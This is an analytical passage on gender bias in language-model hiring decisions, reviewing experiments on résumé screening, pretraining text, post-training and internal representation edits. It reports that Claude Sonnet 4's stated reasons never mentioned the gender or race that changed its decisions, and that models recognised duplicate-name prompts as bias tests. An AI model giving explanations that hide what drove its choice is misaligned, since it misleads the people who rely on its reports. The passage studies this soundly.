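In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed how much the surrounding text can matter. They put women's and men's names and pronouns on 111 real information-technology résumés and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. Most gaps were small in the plain version of the test. They then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page.

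The table gives the results for Meta's careers page, averaged over the four instructions. Gaps are in percentage points, and positive numbers favour women. The last column uses the formula above to estimate what the plain-prompt gap would have been if the company text had changed only the approval rate. For example, Mistral's δ is 0.068 / (0.40 × 0.60) = 0.28, so its estimated gap is 0.28 × 0.87 × 0.13, or 3.2 points.

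| Model | Approval rate, plain | Approval rate, Meta | Gap, plain | Gap, Meta | Expected plain gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 40% | −0.3 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 59% | 3.8 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 68% | 1.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 49% | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | 53% | 0.9 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 83% | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
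| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 80% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The high approval rates in the plain test explain part of the change. GPT-4o already had most of the expected gap before the researchers added the company text. Mistral did not, so the text seems to have changed how that model responded to gender, as well as making it more selective. For several of the other models, the plain gap is within a point of the expected one, a difference that could be chance with so few résumés.

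Selective hiring produced some of the largest gaps. Karvonen and Marks combined Meta's text with an instruction to accept only about the top 10 per cent of candidates, and asked for a short explanation before each answer. With one of the anti-discrimination instructions, GPT-4o approved 34.7 per cent of women and 21.6 per cent of men for interview. With another, it approved 12.6 per cent of women and 6.3 per cent of men. The second gap is about half as large in percentage points but larger as a ratio, since women were twice as likely as men to be approved, compared with 1.6 times as likely in the first case.

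When the researchers deleted the language about diversity from Meta's careers page text, the gaps remained about the same size. Text from Palantir's careers page, for a job in Texas, also led models to favour women. The choice of anti-discrimination instruction mattered more in some cases. With Meta's text, Mistral's gap ranged from 3.7 to 11.3 points depending on the instruction. None of the four instructions reliably removed the gap, and the PNAS researchers had similarly little success when they asked models for gender neutrality.

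The models' explanations did not reveal the problem. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and none of the explanations mentioned either. In one case, the model recommended interviewing an engineer named Tamika Williams, citing her 20 years of experience. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, explaining that most of the experience was in government and the military.

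### Editing the model's representation of gender

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks changed the models internally. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a vector. The researchers ran invented scenarios about women and men through each model and averaged the vectors for each gender. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gave a direction **u** that tracks gender. They then edited every vector **v** as the model processed a résumé:

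**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*) **u**

The product **v** · **u** measures how far the vector lies along the gender direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the values for women and men. The edit sets this product to *b* for every vector and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The researchers did the same for race.

With Meta's text, Mistral's average gender gap fell from 6.8 to 2.4 points. Karvonen and Marks report that the method kept bias below 2.5 points in all cases, but these are averages over the four instructions. The edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points with one instruction and men by 3.2 points with another, and these gaps partly cancelled in the average.

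As a side effect, the edit raised that model's approval rate from 53 to 67 per cent and lowered its score on MMLU, the knowledge test described earlier, by 3.7 points. The other three edited models lost between 0.1 and 1.1 points on MMLU.

Removing the gender direction shrank the gaps on real résumés, even though the direction came from invented scenarios, many of them unrelated to hiring. This is evidence that peculiarities of the résumés didn't create a false gap. It isn't conclusive about names, because the direction is the difference between two averages and could also include things that vary with gender, such as how often a name appears in the training text.

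### Synthetic CVs and tests that cannot detect bias

Thirteen of the models that judged the CVs in Rozado's experiment had also helped to write them. This could not have created the gap by itself, because every CV appeared once with a woman's name and once with a man's. But it could have enlarged the gap, because the CVs were so similar that a slight preference could decide the outcome more often. Model-written CVs may also lack the differences in style and career history that affect decisions about real people.

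Invented documents are riskier when changing the trait under study also means changing their content. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) reports an apparent preference for applicants who seemed more experienced, which could have been mistaken for age bias, but most of it came from how the résumés were constructed. A researcher can change only the name on a résumé, but it is hard to make an applicant older without also changing the dates and experience. Gender tests face the same problem if they signal gender through a career break or a women's society.

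A test may also find no gap because it is unable to detect one. Researchers can check for this with a positive control, a difference that a working test ought to detect. *Minimal But Conditional* first confirmed that its three models responded to real differences in candidate quality. It then tried to provoke bias by weakening the candidates, making the prompt more casual and adding language about cultural fit. The gender and race gaps stayed very small. These results are stronger evidence of equal treatment than a single null result, and they suggest that company language doesn't bring out large gaps in every model.

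A positive control has to be hard enough to expose a model that rates almost everyone highly. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, all 13 model versions gave different scores to a strong, a good and a weak résumé, each written for a different job. A harder test then scored the same résumés for jobs they weren't written for. For a human resources post, the fast version of ChatGPT gave the matching résumé 83, one from banking fraud prevention 61 and one from finance 24. The fast version of Grok gave them 92, 92 and 89. Grok had shown little sign of bias, but high scores for almost everyone can hide a gender gap, just as a very high approval rate can.

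Vohra and Ravikiran tested how small a gap their analysis could detect by planting artificial gaps in their data. The analysis measured a planted gap of 0.50 rank places as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it couldn't distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. The null results in their 36 planned comparisons, some of which were between women and men, therefore don't rule out a small gap in the rankings.

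Models may also respond differently when a prompt is recognisable as a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one application under names suggesting different races, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89 per cent of cases. They also gave equal ranks to copies that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may simply be a sensible response to otherwise identical applications. When shown a single application, the models almost never mentioned a fairness test. Tests that swap names one application at a time are therefore less open to this objection than tests that show obvious duplicates together.

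### Which results survive

The main objections do not explain the preference for women in forced choices. Rozado balanced the order of the candidates, found no gap when neutral labels hid their gender, and found a larger one when the CVs stated it. Its size is much less certain, because the figure of 56.9 per cent applies to choices between closely matched candidates, and the same models showed a far smaller gap when they rated the CVs separately.

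The small advantage in scores also holds up, because no single artefact affects all the experiments that found it. *JobFair* used real résumés without names, so neither invented documents nor the tokenisation of names can explain its result. Gaebler and colleagues scored real applications one at a time, which rules out position bias.

Tiny gaps in yes-or-no tests are harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues found gaps below one point in most of the 13 models they tested, but they measured these gaps with one kind of prompt and only at the approval rates it produced. A stricter cut-off or more company detail could enlarge the gaps, as Karvonen and Marks found with older models. Results from Vohra and Ravikiran and from *Minimal But Conditional* make large gaps less likely in current models but don't rule out small ones.

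In the PNAS study, the gap changed direction between male-dominated and female-dominated jobs, and this pattern is also hard to dismiss as an artefact. Differences in approval rates between jobs can widen or narrow a gap but can't reverse it. A poor choice of names would probably bias the results in the same direction in every occupation, although a model could still respond differently to the same name in different jobs. For instance, a name that suggests a certain age might help an applicant for one post and hurt an applicant for another.

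These objections apply more strongly to the evidence that models favour men. The preference for men in Wen and colleagues' rankings may come from the order of the résumés. Wilson and Caliskan's results for embedding models changed when they shortened the documents, and their racial results reversed when they matched the names for frequency. Repeating their gender test with names matched for both frequency and token length would show how much of the advantage for men remains.

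## Skew in the pretraining text

A gap that survives changes to the test must come from the model, and the most common explanation is that the model learned it from its pretraining text. The argument has three premises:

1. Pretraining text links many occupations to one gender.
2. A model that learns to predict this text also learns the links.
3. The links affect the model's decisions about candidates.

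The first two have good evidence behind them. The third has very little.

### How word counts become a preference

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training penalises it by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose "The mechanic said that" occurs 100 times in the text, followed by "he" 90 times and by "she" 10 times. If the model gives "he" a probability of *p* and "she" the remaining 1 − *p*, the total penalty is

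*−90 ln p − 10 ln(1 − p)*

| Probability of "he" | Total penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 69.3 |
| 0.90 | 32.5 |
| 0.99 | 47.0 |

The penalty is lowest when the model gives "he" a probability of 0.90, which is its share in the text. The objective therefore rewards copying an imbalance but not exaggerating it. The model can still exaggerate the imbalance when it generates text, because it will write "he" every time if it always picks its most likely word.

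Large base models associate occupations with gender. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a 530-billion-parameter model preferred male words for 78 per cent of 323 occupations in a next-word test like the one OpenAI ran on GPT-3. *Scaling Language Models* found no consistent relationship between size and gender bias in the Gopher models, and the results changed with the wording of the test.

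This skew doesn't by itself explain a hiring decision. If "she" rarely follows "mechanic" in the text, the model will expect a female mechanic less often, but it won't necessarily rate her as less employable. The third premise holds only if the model treats typical candidates as better ones, which the training objective doesn't require.

### From Dolma to OLMo

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest test of the first two premises. Its final version appeared at the Language Resources and Evaluation Conference in May 2026. The paper traces gender-occupation links from Dolma, a public corpus of about three trillion tokens, into the models trained on it. The Allen Institute for AI used Dolma to train OLMo 7B, a forerunner of OLMo 3.

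The researchers sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the gendered words that appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Female words made up more than half of these gendered words for only 28 occupations, with "homemaker" the highest at 84.8 per cent. Women were also scarcer in the text than in the American workforce. A model trained on such text should reflect what people write about jobs more than who holds them, and Kotek and colleagues found that chat models' pronoun choices matched people's perceptions more closely than they matched official job statistics.

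Thaler and colleagues then had three versions of OLMo 7B write about workers in each occupation: the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and a version after supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimisation. They used 23 prompts at four randomness settings, with 50 responses for each combination, and collected more than three million texts. They counted a text as female or male only if all its gendered words were of one gender, and discarded the rest.

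They used three measures. One is the average distance between women's share and an even split, which ignores direction:

*distance = average of |women's share − 0.5|*

Another measure is the average shift, which is women's share in a model's texts minus their share in Dolma. The last is the correlation between the two shares across occupations.

| | Distance from an even split | Average shift in women's share |
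|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | – |
| Base model | 0.35 | −8.5 points |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.21 | +10.5 points |
| After preference optimisation | 0.25 | +27.1 points |

The base model's shares of women correlated strongly with those in Dolma, but women appeared even less often in its output than in the text. Thaler and colleagues call this amplification. The effect held across prompts and settings, which together explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in the models' results.

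The method may have produced some of the amplification. In Dolma, the researchers counted every gendered word, but they discarded any model response that contained words of both genders, so a story about a female mechanic and her brother would be excluded. If stories about women mention men more often than stories about men mention women, this rule lowers women's share by itself.

Instruction tuning reversed the overall lean, from men in Dolma to women in the final model, though both are the same distance (0.25) from an even split. The model's correlation with Dolma fell to between moderate and low. In architecture and engineering, women's share rose from about 19 per cent in Dolma to about 70 per cent in the final model.

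Women's share rose much less in manual work, by 10 points in construction and 7 points in installation and repair in the final model, so these jobs stayed mostly male. Post-training raised women's share in almost all occupations but only partly removed the occupational stereotype.

The base model completed openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber", while the tuned models answered requests to describe a person, so the prompts may account for some of the difference between their results. The two tuned models received the same prompts, however, so prompts cannot explain the 16.6 points that preference optimisation added.

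Word counts can account for the rise in women's average share after supervised fine-tuning, but not for the further rise after preference optimisation. According to the figures for Dolma, women's average share in that corpus was between 25 and 34 per cent, which implies 36 to 44 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning data, 39 per cent of the gendered associations were female, so the model could have been matching its new text. After preference optimisation, women's average share was between 52 and 61 per cent, although the preferred responses in that data leaned male. The rejected responses leaned male more strongly, and preference optimisation trains a model on the contrast between preferred and rejected responses.

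### Changing the text

A model can learn only from its training data, so a correlation between gender skew in the model and in the data is expected. Whether the pairing of occupations with pronouns causes the model's skew still needs testing, and the best way is to change the pronouns in the training text and train again.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, did this with two sizes of OLMo 2. They started from an early point in pretraining and picked WinoBias sentence pairs that the model got right with the stereotypical pronoun and wrong with the other. In the next batch of training text, they found the documents that mentioned those occupations and switched the stereotypical pronouns to the other gender. They trained the model on the altered batch and, for comparison, separately on the original.

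The altered text reduced but did not eliminate the stereotype gap in both models, for both mostly male and mostly female occupations. Since the batches differed only in their pronouns, this is causal evidence for the second premise. However, the models had already trained on unaltered text, and Nadkarni and colleagues state that they have not isolated the only cause.

*Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020) describes an experiment that gave BERT extra pretraining on Wikipedia sentences with the genders swapped. In some runs, the link between gender and profession reversed.

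Other results show that models do more than copy the frequencies in their training data. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examines systems that translate speech into languages where a speaker's gender affects the grammar. One system produced a feminine form in 197 cases, and in 173 of them the feminine was the rarer form of that term in the training data. Cues in the speaker's voice may have outweighed the frequencies.

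The training method can also affect which pronouns a model uses. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares models trained on the same text, either to predict the next word or to fill in hidden words. The models trained to fill in hidden words used gender-neutral pronouns much more often.

Such experiments are rare because pretraining takes so much compute. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) proposes using very small models instead, which reduces a run from over 500 GPU-hours to under 30. It is still unclear whether findings from these small models apply to the strongest current models.

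### From links to hiring decisions

The most direct evidence for the third premise comes from the nine base models that Wang and colleagues put through their forced-choice hiring test. The researchers ranked 177 occupations by their share of women, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. For an occupation with average pay and employment, their estimates give

*log discrimination ratio = −0.001 + 0.053 × rank*

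The base models chose women and men equally often at the male end of the scale, and chose women about 5 per cent more often at the female end. This slope is statistically significant, and post-training can't have created it, because these models had none.

This is still weak support, because the base models' choices were close to random, and gender and qualifications together explained almost none of the variation. Base models aren't trained to follow an instruction to pick a candidate, so their answers may reveal little about what they have learned.

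It is also unclear how much of the slope remains after post-training. In matched pairs of models, post-training changed the slope by −0.017, with a standard error of 0.025, which is compatible with no change but also with the slope disappearing. Among all 20 post-trained models, the slope was 0.038 and not distinguishable from zero. The evidence that post-trained models have an occupation pattern comes mainly from other experiments, such as the PNAS study and Rozado's.

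### The missing advantage for men

The explanation predicts that models will favour women in mostly female occupations and men in mostly male ones, and several experiments found something like this. It also predicts an overall advantage for men, because 192 of the 220 occupations in Dolma appear with male words at least as often as with female ones. A model that treated typical candidates as better ones would therefore favour men for most jobs.

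Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models fit that prediction, but most chat models do the opposite. Post-training doesn't explain the whole discrepancy, because the base models that Wang and colleagues tested already chose women 2.6 per cent more often than men and showed no preference for men even in the most male-dominated occupations.

The pretraining text could still be responsible if it mentions women less but praises them more. Gadhia and colleagues found some evidence for this. When they stated a worker's gender, the base version of OLMo 3 wrote stories that portrayed women more favourably than men, by 0.20 standard deviations on a measure of social regard. General sentiment did not differ significantly. Occupation had a much larger effect, with teachers scoring 2.15 standard deviations above mechanics. The experiment covered one model and did not test whether the tone of a story is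 related to hiring choices.

Another reply is that the training text reflects employers who already favour women slightly. Wang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 169 correspondence experiments from 2005 to 2020, in which women received 4 per cent more positive responses than men. The base models' figure of 2.6 per cent is close. But the similarity could be a coincidence, particularly because the models' choices were so noisy. Showing that the models learned this preference from the training text would require an analysis of how that text describes hiring.

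There is even less evidence that recent text in particular favours women. In *From n-gram to Attention*, Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025) trained small models on Wikipedia from 2018, 2020 and 2024, and measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite. For one type of model, the averages were 34, 47 and 45 per cent respectively, where 50 is neutral. The date of the text affected the results, but there was no steady trend. The test covers nine kinds of bias and does not measure hiring.

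One reply is that the skew could come from text written by other models. Pretraining data can now contain chatbot output from the web, as well as questions and answers that developers add deliberately. If post-training made earlier chatbots favour women, their output could carry that preference into the next generation's pretraining data. A base model would then lean towards women before its own post-training began.

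The two generations of OLMo fit this account. Women appeared less often in the output of the base version of OLMo 7B than in its training text. In nearly all of 84 occupations, the base version of OLMo 3 described workers as women more often than would be expected from US labour statistics. But the prompts differed, and the OLMo 3 prompt listed gender as a detail to fill in, which may have shifted the model away from its defaults. Gadhia and colleagues examined OLMo 3's fine-tuning data but not its pretraining text, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

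Kabir and colleagues tested whether a small amount of model-written text can affect a model trained on it. They added 1,000 stereotyped sentences written by GPT-4o to about 1.5 million sentences from Wikipedia, making up 0.07 per cent of the total. The average score of their small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, rose from 0.43 to 0.52. In somewhat larger models it fell from 0.51 to 0.49, so the effect may not extend to models of a useful size. The added sentences were also deliberately biased, unlike most chatbot output. A better test would remove model-written text from a modern corpus, retrain the base model and repeat the hiring experiment.

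### How much the text explains

Pretraining text is the best-supported source of the occupation pattern. The text links gender with occupation, changing its pronouns changes what models learn, and base models show the pattern in hiring before any post-training. The size of the effect on decisions is less certain because the evidence comes from one experiment with noisy base models.

How much of the overall advantage for women comes from pretraining depends on the measure. In the matched models that Wang and colleagues tested, the log discrimination ratio was 0.026 before post-training and 0.126 after, so by that measure pretraining accounts for only about a fifth of the advantage.

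But post-training also made the models respond far more strongly to qualifications. If a model chooses almost at random, every factor seems to have a small effect, and all the effects grow when its choices become more consistent. Dividing the advantage for women by the effect of a year's work experience removes this problem:

*before post-training: 0.0255 / 0.0938 = 0.27 years*

*after post-training: 0.1263 / 0.3994 = 0.32 years*

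Measured against experience, most of the preference for women was already present in the base models. Measured against grades, it increased more with post-training, from 0.18 to 0.25 standard deviations. The figures for the base models are imprecise, but they suggest that much of the preference may have come from pretraining and that post-training made the models act on it more consistently. An employer would still see a gap about five times as large from the post-trained models as from the base models. If the base models' training text resembled Dolma, they did not learn to favour women from the balance of male and female words.

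## The effect of post-training

Women may have an advantage because developers train their models not to discriminate against them, and this training goes too far. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) calls this the overcorrection hypothesis. The paper detected 22 gender biases across six chat models and three tasks, and all of them favoured women. Overcorrection would also fit the shift that Gao and colleagues describe, from a 2023 model that favoured men to later ones that mostly favour women.

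According to *Biases in the Blind Spot*, two good ways to test the hypothesis are to compare a base model with its post-trained version, and to vary the occupation and check whether women keep their advantage in mostly male jobs. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) uses both methods.

### Twenty-nine models and 177 occupations

The 177 occupations cover nearly half of American employment. For each one, Wang and colleagues generated 100 candidates from official data on the skills, schooling and experience the job requires. They used GPT-4o to help turn these attributes into résumés without names or pronouns. They then made eight versions of each résumé, adding a block of personal information with a different combination of gender, race and disability status to each.

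From these versions they drew 400 pairs per occupation, always with two different candidates, which gives 70,800 comparisons for each model. The model read the job requirements and the two résumés, in random order, and answered "1" or "2". The researchers then fitted the equation

*ln(odds of choosing A over B) = β × gender difference + the weighted differences in everything else*

The gender difference is 1 if A is a woman and B is a man, −1 if the reverse, and 0 if they have the same gender. "Everything else" covers qualifications, race, disability and the order of the résumés. β is therefore the log discrimination ratio for two candidates who differ only in gender.

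All 20 post-trained models favoured women. They include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and open models with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters. Their pooled β was 0.119, which corresponds to the 13 per cent advantage described earlier. An extra year of education had about the same effect (0.122). An extra year of work experience had a much larger effect (0.522), so the preference for women was equivalent to less than three months of experience.

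Women also kept their advantage in male-dominated jobs. For an occupation with average pay and employment, the fitted advantage is 11 per cent at the male end of the scale and 15 per cent at the female end. A model that only reproduced occupational stereotypes would not favour women in male-dominated jobs.

To isolate the effect of post-training, Wang and colleagues compared ten matched pairs of base and post-trained models: five from Alibaba's Qwen family, three from Meta's Llama and two from OLMo 3. They couldn't include GPT-5 and Gemini, because the developers don't publish the base models. Across the ten pairs, β was about five times as large in the post-trained models as in the base models (an increase of 396 per cent).

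The pairs do not perfectly isolate the effect of post-training. Two post-trained Qwen models share one base model, and the base model for Llama 3.3 70B comes from an earlier release, Llama 3.1. Some of the base models may also reflect the post-training of earlier models. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that Alibaba used its previous generation of assistants to filter the pretraining data for Qwen 2.5 and to write some of it. If those assistants favoured women, the two Qwen 2.5 pairs understate the effect of post-training.

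### Whether post-training "amplifies" the preference

The fivefold increase in the models' response to gender was part of a broader change. The base models chose almost at random, and post-training made them respond more strongly to almost everything. The equation's measure of fit (a pseudo-R²) rose from about zero for the base models to 0.29 for the post-trained ones, and the weights on qualifications rose by between 235 and 352 per cent.

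Wang and colleagues report both increases but do not divide one by the other. The earlier comparison with work experience and grades extends to all the qualifications in the matched pairs:

| Factor | Base | Post-trained | Growth | Growth of the gender effect relative to this factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 0.0255 | 0.1263 | 5.0 times | – |
| Year of education | 0.0214 | 0.0967 | 4.5 times | 1.1 times |
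| Year of work experience | 0.0938 | 0.3994 | 4.3 times | 1.2 times |
| General skills | 0.0741 | 0.3041 | 4.1 times | 1.2 times |
| Grades | 0.1422 | 0.4964 | 3.5 times | 1.4 times |
| Technology skills | 0.0881 | 0.2953 | 3.4 times | 1.5 times |

Relative to the effect of qualifications, the gender effect grew by a factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.5. This estimate is uncertain because the gender effect in the base models is small and imprecise. A rough 95 per cent range for the growth of the gender effect itself is 3.5 to 7 times, which puts its growth relative to qualifications between about 0.8 and 2, so the data are compatible with no relative change.

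The form of the equation explains why random choices shrink every coefficient. Suppose a model gives each candidate a value *V*, adds random noise of typical size *s*, and picks the higher total. Under the usual assumptions of a logit model, the log odds of choosing A are

*(V_A − V_B) / s*

Each estimated weight is an attribute's true weight divided by *s*, the scale of the noise. If training cuts *s* to a quarter, all the estimated weights quadruple, although the true weights stay the same.

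A base model may be noisy in an even simpler way, by failing to do the task. Suppose that it ignores the question four times out of five, answering "1" or "2" at random, and otherwise chooses exactly as its post-trained version does. The post-trained models pick the woman 53.15 per cent of the time when the candidates are equally qualified, so the base model would pick her

*0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 53.15 = 50.63 per cent*

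of the time. The log odds are then 0.025, almost exactly the figure for the real base models. In this example, post-training has taught the model to answer the question and has done nothing to its preference for women.

A change in noise can't fully explain these increases, however, because it would have made every effect grow by the same factor. The penalty for disabled candidates grew by a factor of only 2.5, less than any of the qualification weights did. Wang and colleagues describe this as a worsening of 152 per cent, which is true in absolute terms, but the penalty shrank relative to qualifications. Post-training did change how models treat particular groups, but by much less than the headline percentages suggest.

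The absolute effect may matter more to an employer than the relative one. The next table, calculated from the fitted equation, shows how many percentage points a candidate gains against a male rival by being a woman.

| Candidate's work experience | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the rival's | +0.6 | +3.2 |
| 3 years less | +0.6 | +2.3 |
| 10 years less | +0.5 | +0.2 |

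If the equation holds over that range, post-training makes gender matter much more when candidates are similar and less when they are very unequal, because the stronger response to qualifications then determines the choice. "Amplifies" is a fair word for the effect on a shortlist of close competitors, but not for how much weight gender has compared with experience or education.

### A second comparison, using names

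Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, ran a similar experiment on other pairs of base and post-trained models, one pair from each of ten developers. The models had 14 to 35 billion parameters, and the task was again to choose between two applicants. But the applicants' names indicated their gender and race, and no form stated either. The 76 occupations were mostly white-collar jobs that require a degree. The researchers ran each version of a comparison 20 times, ten in each order, for 121,600 runs per model.

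Giving an applicant a woman's name raised the callback rate by 2.0 percentage points in the base models, and post-training added 1.1 points. More than half of the increase came from one model, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3, whose gap went from 3.3 to 9.8 points. Without that model, the increase was 0.5 points, which was still statistically significant. Rounded to the nearest point, the gap in favor of women rose in four model families, fell in three and stayed the same in three.

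The two experiments found fairly similar gaps in post-trained models but different gaps in base models, so their estimates of how much post-training adds also differ. For closely matched candidates, the coefficients from Wang and colleagues translate into gaps of 0.6 points before post-training and 3.2 after. The gaps here are 2.0 points before and 3.1 after.

The rescaling argument is a partial explanation. The base models that Bone and colleagues tested already responded to qualifications, which explained 9.3 per cent of the variation in callback rates, compared with 16.5 per cent after post-training. Post-training therefore had less noise to remove, so every effect had less room to grow. On simple averages of the published estimates, the weight on matching skills grew by a factor of 2.3, the weight on a matching job title by 1.9, and the gender effect by about 1.5. In this experiment,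 gender therefore mattered slightly less relative to qualifications after post-training.

Post-training did not shift gender preferences as consistently across model families as it shifted age preferences, so the test could detect a more general effect on group preferences. Post-trained models were 3.6 points less likely than base models to call back applicants over 40, and the shift was negative in eight of the ten families.

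The way the prompt conveys gender may also matter. A block that lists gender, race and disability looks like an equal-opportunities form, and post-trained models may have learned to respond to such forms in particular. Rozado's results suggest the difference would be modest, since adding a gender label to the names raised women's share of selections by only 2 points. But Rozado tested only one set of models, with a one-line label. Running the same base and post-trained pairs with names and then with the form would show whether the format matters.

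### Pay and the share of women in an occupation

In the base models that Wang and colleagues tested, the advantage for women did not vary detectably with an occupation's pay, but after post-training it was larger in better-paid occupations. For an occupation with a middling share of women, the fitted advantage in the matched post-trained models is about 9 per cent where wages are one standard deviation below average and 18 per cent where they are one standard deviation above, compared with 2 and 3 per cent in the base models. The advantage also grew somewhat in occupations that employ more people.

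Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found the opposite wage gradient with Indian job advertisements, where models favoured men most for higher-wage roles. Their models chose between equally qualified candidates too, so the format is unlikely to explain the contradiction.

Rescaling could account for some of the gradient. The base models' slope was 0.0046 per standard deviation of wages. Five times that would be 0.023, and the actual slope after post-training was 0.037. The base slope is too imprecise to say how much of the rest is new. Less noise in the models' responses about well-paid jobs can't explain the gradient on its own, because it would raise all the weights in those jobs, and the weight on work experience fell by about a fifth for each standard deviation of wages.

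Post-training data may contain more about women's exclusion from senior and well-paid jobs than from badly paid ones, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

The occupation pattern is the clearest sign that post-training does more than remove noise. On the scale used in the previous section, the slope was 0.054 in the matched base models and 0.037 after post-training. If it had grown as much as the qualification weights, it would have reached between 0.18 and 0.25. The base slope is imprecise, but chance alone would rarely produce a shortfall this large.

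Post-training raised the height of the line through the occupations and left its slope roughly unchanged. Relative to qualifications, the height changed little and the slope nearly disappeared. Either way, women's advantage became more uniform across occupations. The overcorrection hypothesis predicts this kind of result, which is stronger evidence for it than the fivefold increase in the average.

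### Stories about workers, stage by stage

Neither hiring experiment breaks the ten pairs down by stage of post-training. The best source on individual stages is the experiment by Gadhia and colleagues, in which four versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 wrote stories about workers. In half of the experiment, the prompt left the worker's gender open, and a second language model classified the worker in each of the 9,600 resulting stories as female, male or unclear. In a check on stories with a known gender, this classifier was right 90.5 per cent of the time.

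The table compares the odds of a female worker at each stage with the odds in the base model. The last column applies each ratio to an occupation in which the base model wrote about women half the time.

| Latest training stage | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Share of women, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
| Preference optimisation | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
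| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

Every stage shows a clear increase over the base model, but the differences between the later stages are unclear because their intervals overlap almost completely. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about three-quarters of the total change on a logarithmic scale. The last stage rewarded the model for answers that a program can check, and such tasks are unlikely to have taught it much about gender.

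Occupation still mattered far more than training. Compared with artists, the odds of writing about a woman were 8.21 times as high for secretaries and 7.40 times as high for nurses, but only 0.016 times as high for mechanics and 0.006 times as high for carpenters. If 1 per cent of a model's carpenters are women, an odds ratio of 3.14 raises the share to only about 3 per cent. The final model wrote about women more often than American labour statistics would imply in all but the most male-dominated occupations, where it still wrote almost entirely about men.

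The fine-tuning data contains no obvious cause of the shift, since its 7.7 per cent surplus of female words is too small to explain it.

In the other half of the experiment, the prompt stated the worker's gender. Post-training made stories about men more varied in content, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations depending on the stage. The gain for women was 0.27 after supervised fine-tuning and indistinguishable from zero after the later stages. The stories also became less positive in tone, with a smaller drop for women (1.23 standard deviations by the final stage) than for men (1.63).

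When the model chose the gender itself, there was no difference in variety, and the difference in tone was reversed. Post-training thus seems to affect how the model responds to an explicit mention of gender. This fits the suspicion that the form Wang and colleagues used produces a stronger reaction than a name would, although a difference in storytelling is only indirect evidence about hiring.

Stories and hiring decisions can in fact diverge within one model family. Bone and colleagues ran their hiring test on each stage of a larger OLMo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters:

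| Version | Effect of a woman's name on callbacks | Weight on matching skills |
|---|---|---|
| Base | +2.6 points | 1.30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +2.6 points | 1.94 |
| Preference optimisation | +2.3 points | 2.27 |
| Final model | +2.4 points | 2.38 |

The weight on skills nearly doubled, but the gender effect did not change. The penalty for being over 40 doubled from 5 to 10 points during supervised fine-tuning, so the test could detect changes. If the smaller model behaves similarly, post-training made OLMo 3 include many more women in its stories about work without making it more likely to select them for interviews. The number of women in a model's stories is therefore a poor predictor of its hiring decisions.

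### Inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the point in OLMo 3 32B at which gender begins to affect the choice. They took 1,770 pairs in which both candidates were White men without a disability, and changed the first candidate's label to female. At each layer, they compared the vector at the end of the changed prompt, **h**′, with the vector at the end of the original, **h**:

*effect* = (**h**′ − **h**) · (**w**₁ − **w**₂)

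Here **w**₁ and **w**₂ are the vectors the model uses to score the answers "1" and "2". A positive effect means the label "female" pushes the model towards choosing that candidate. The researchers averaged the effect over all pairs and subtracted the base model's average from the post-trained model's.

The difference for gender was close to zero in the early layers, became positive in deeper layers and reached 0.267 at the last one. Its average over all layers was 0.094. At the last layer, the equivalent figure was 0.440 for changing the label from White to Black and −0.083 for changing it from non-disabled to disabled.

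The result at the last layer mostly restates the model's behaviour, because the product there largely determines the odds of the two answers. The results for the middle layers are more informative but less certain, since they depend on the assumption that those layers already represent the answer in the same directions as the last one. The scaling problem also applies here, because without the same measurement for a qualification, such as an extra year of experience, the analysis can't show whether post-training strengthened the signal for gender in particular or all the signals behind the decision.

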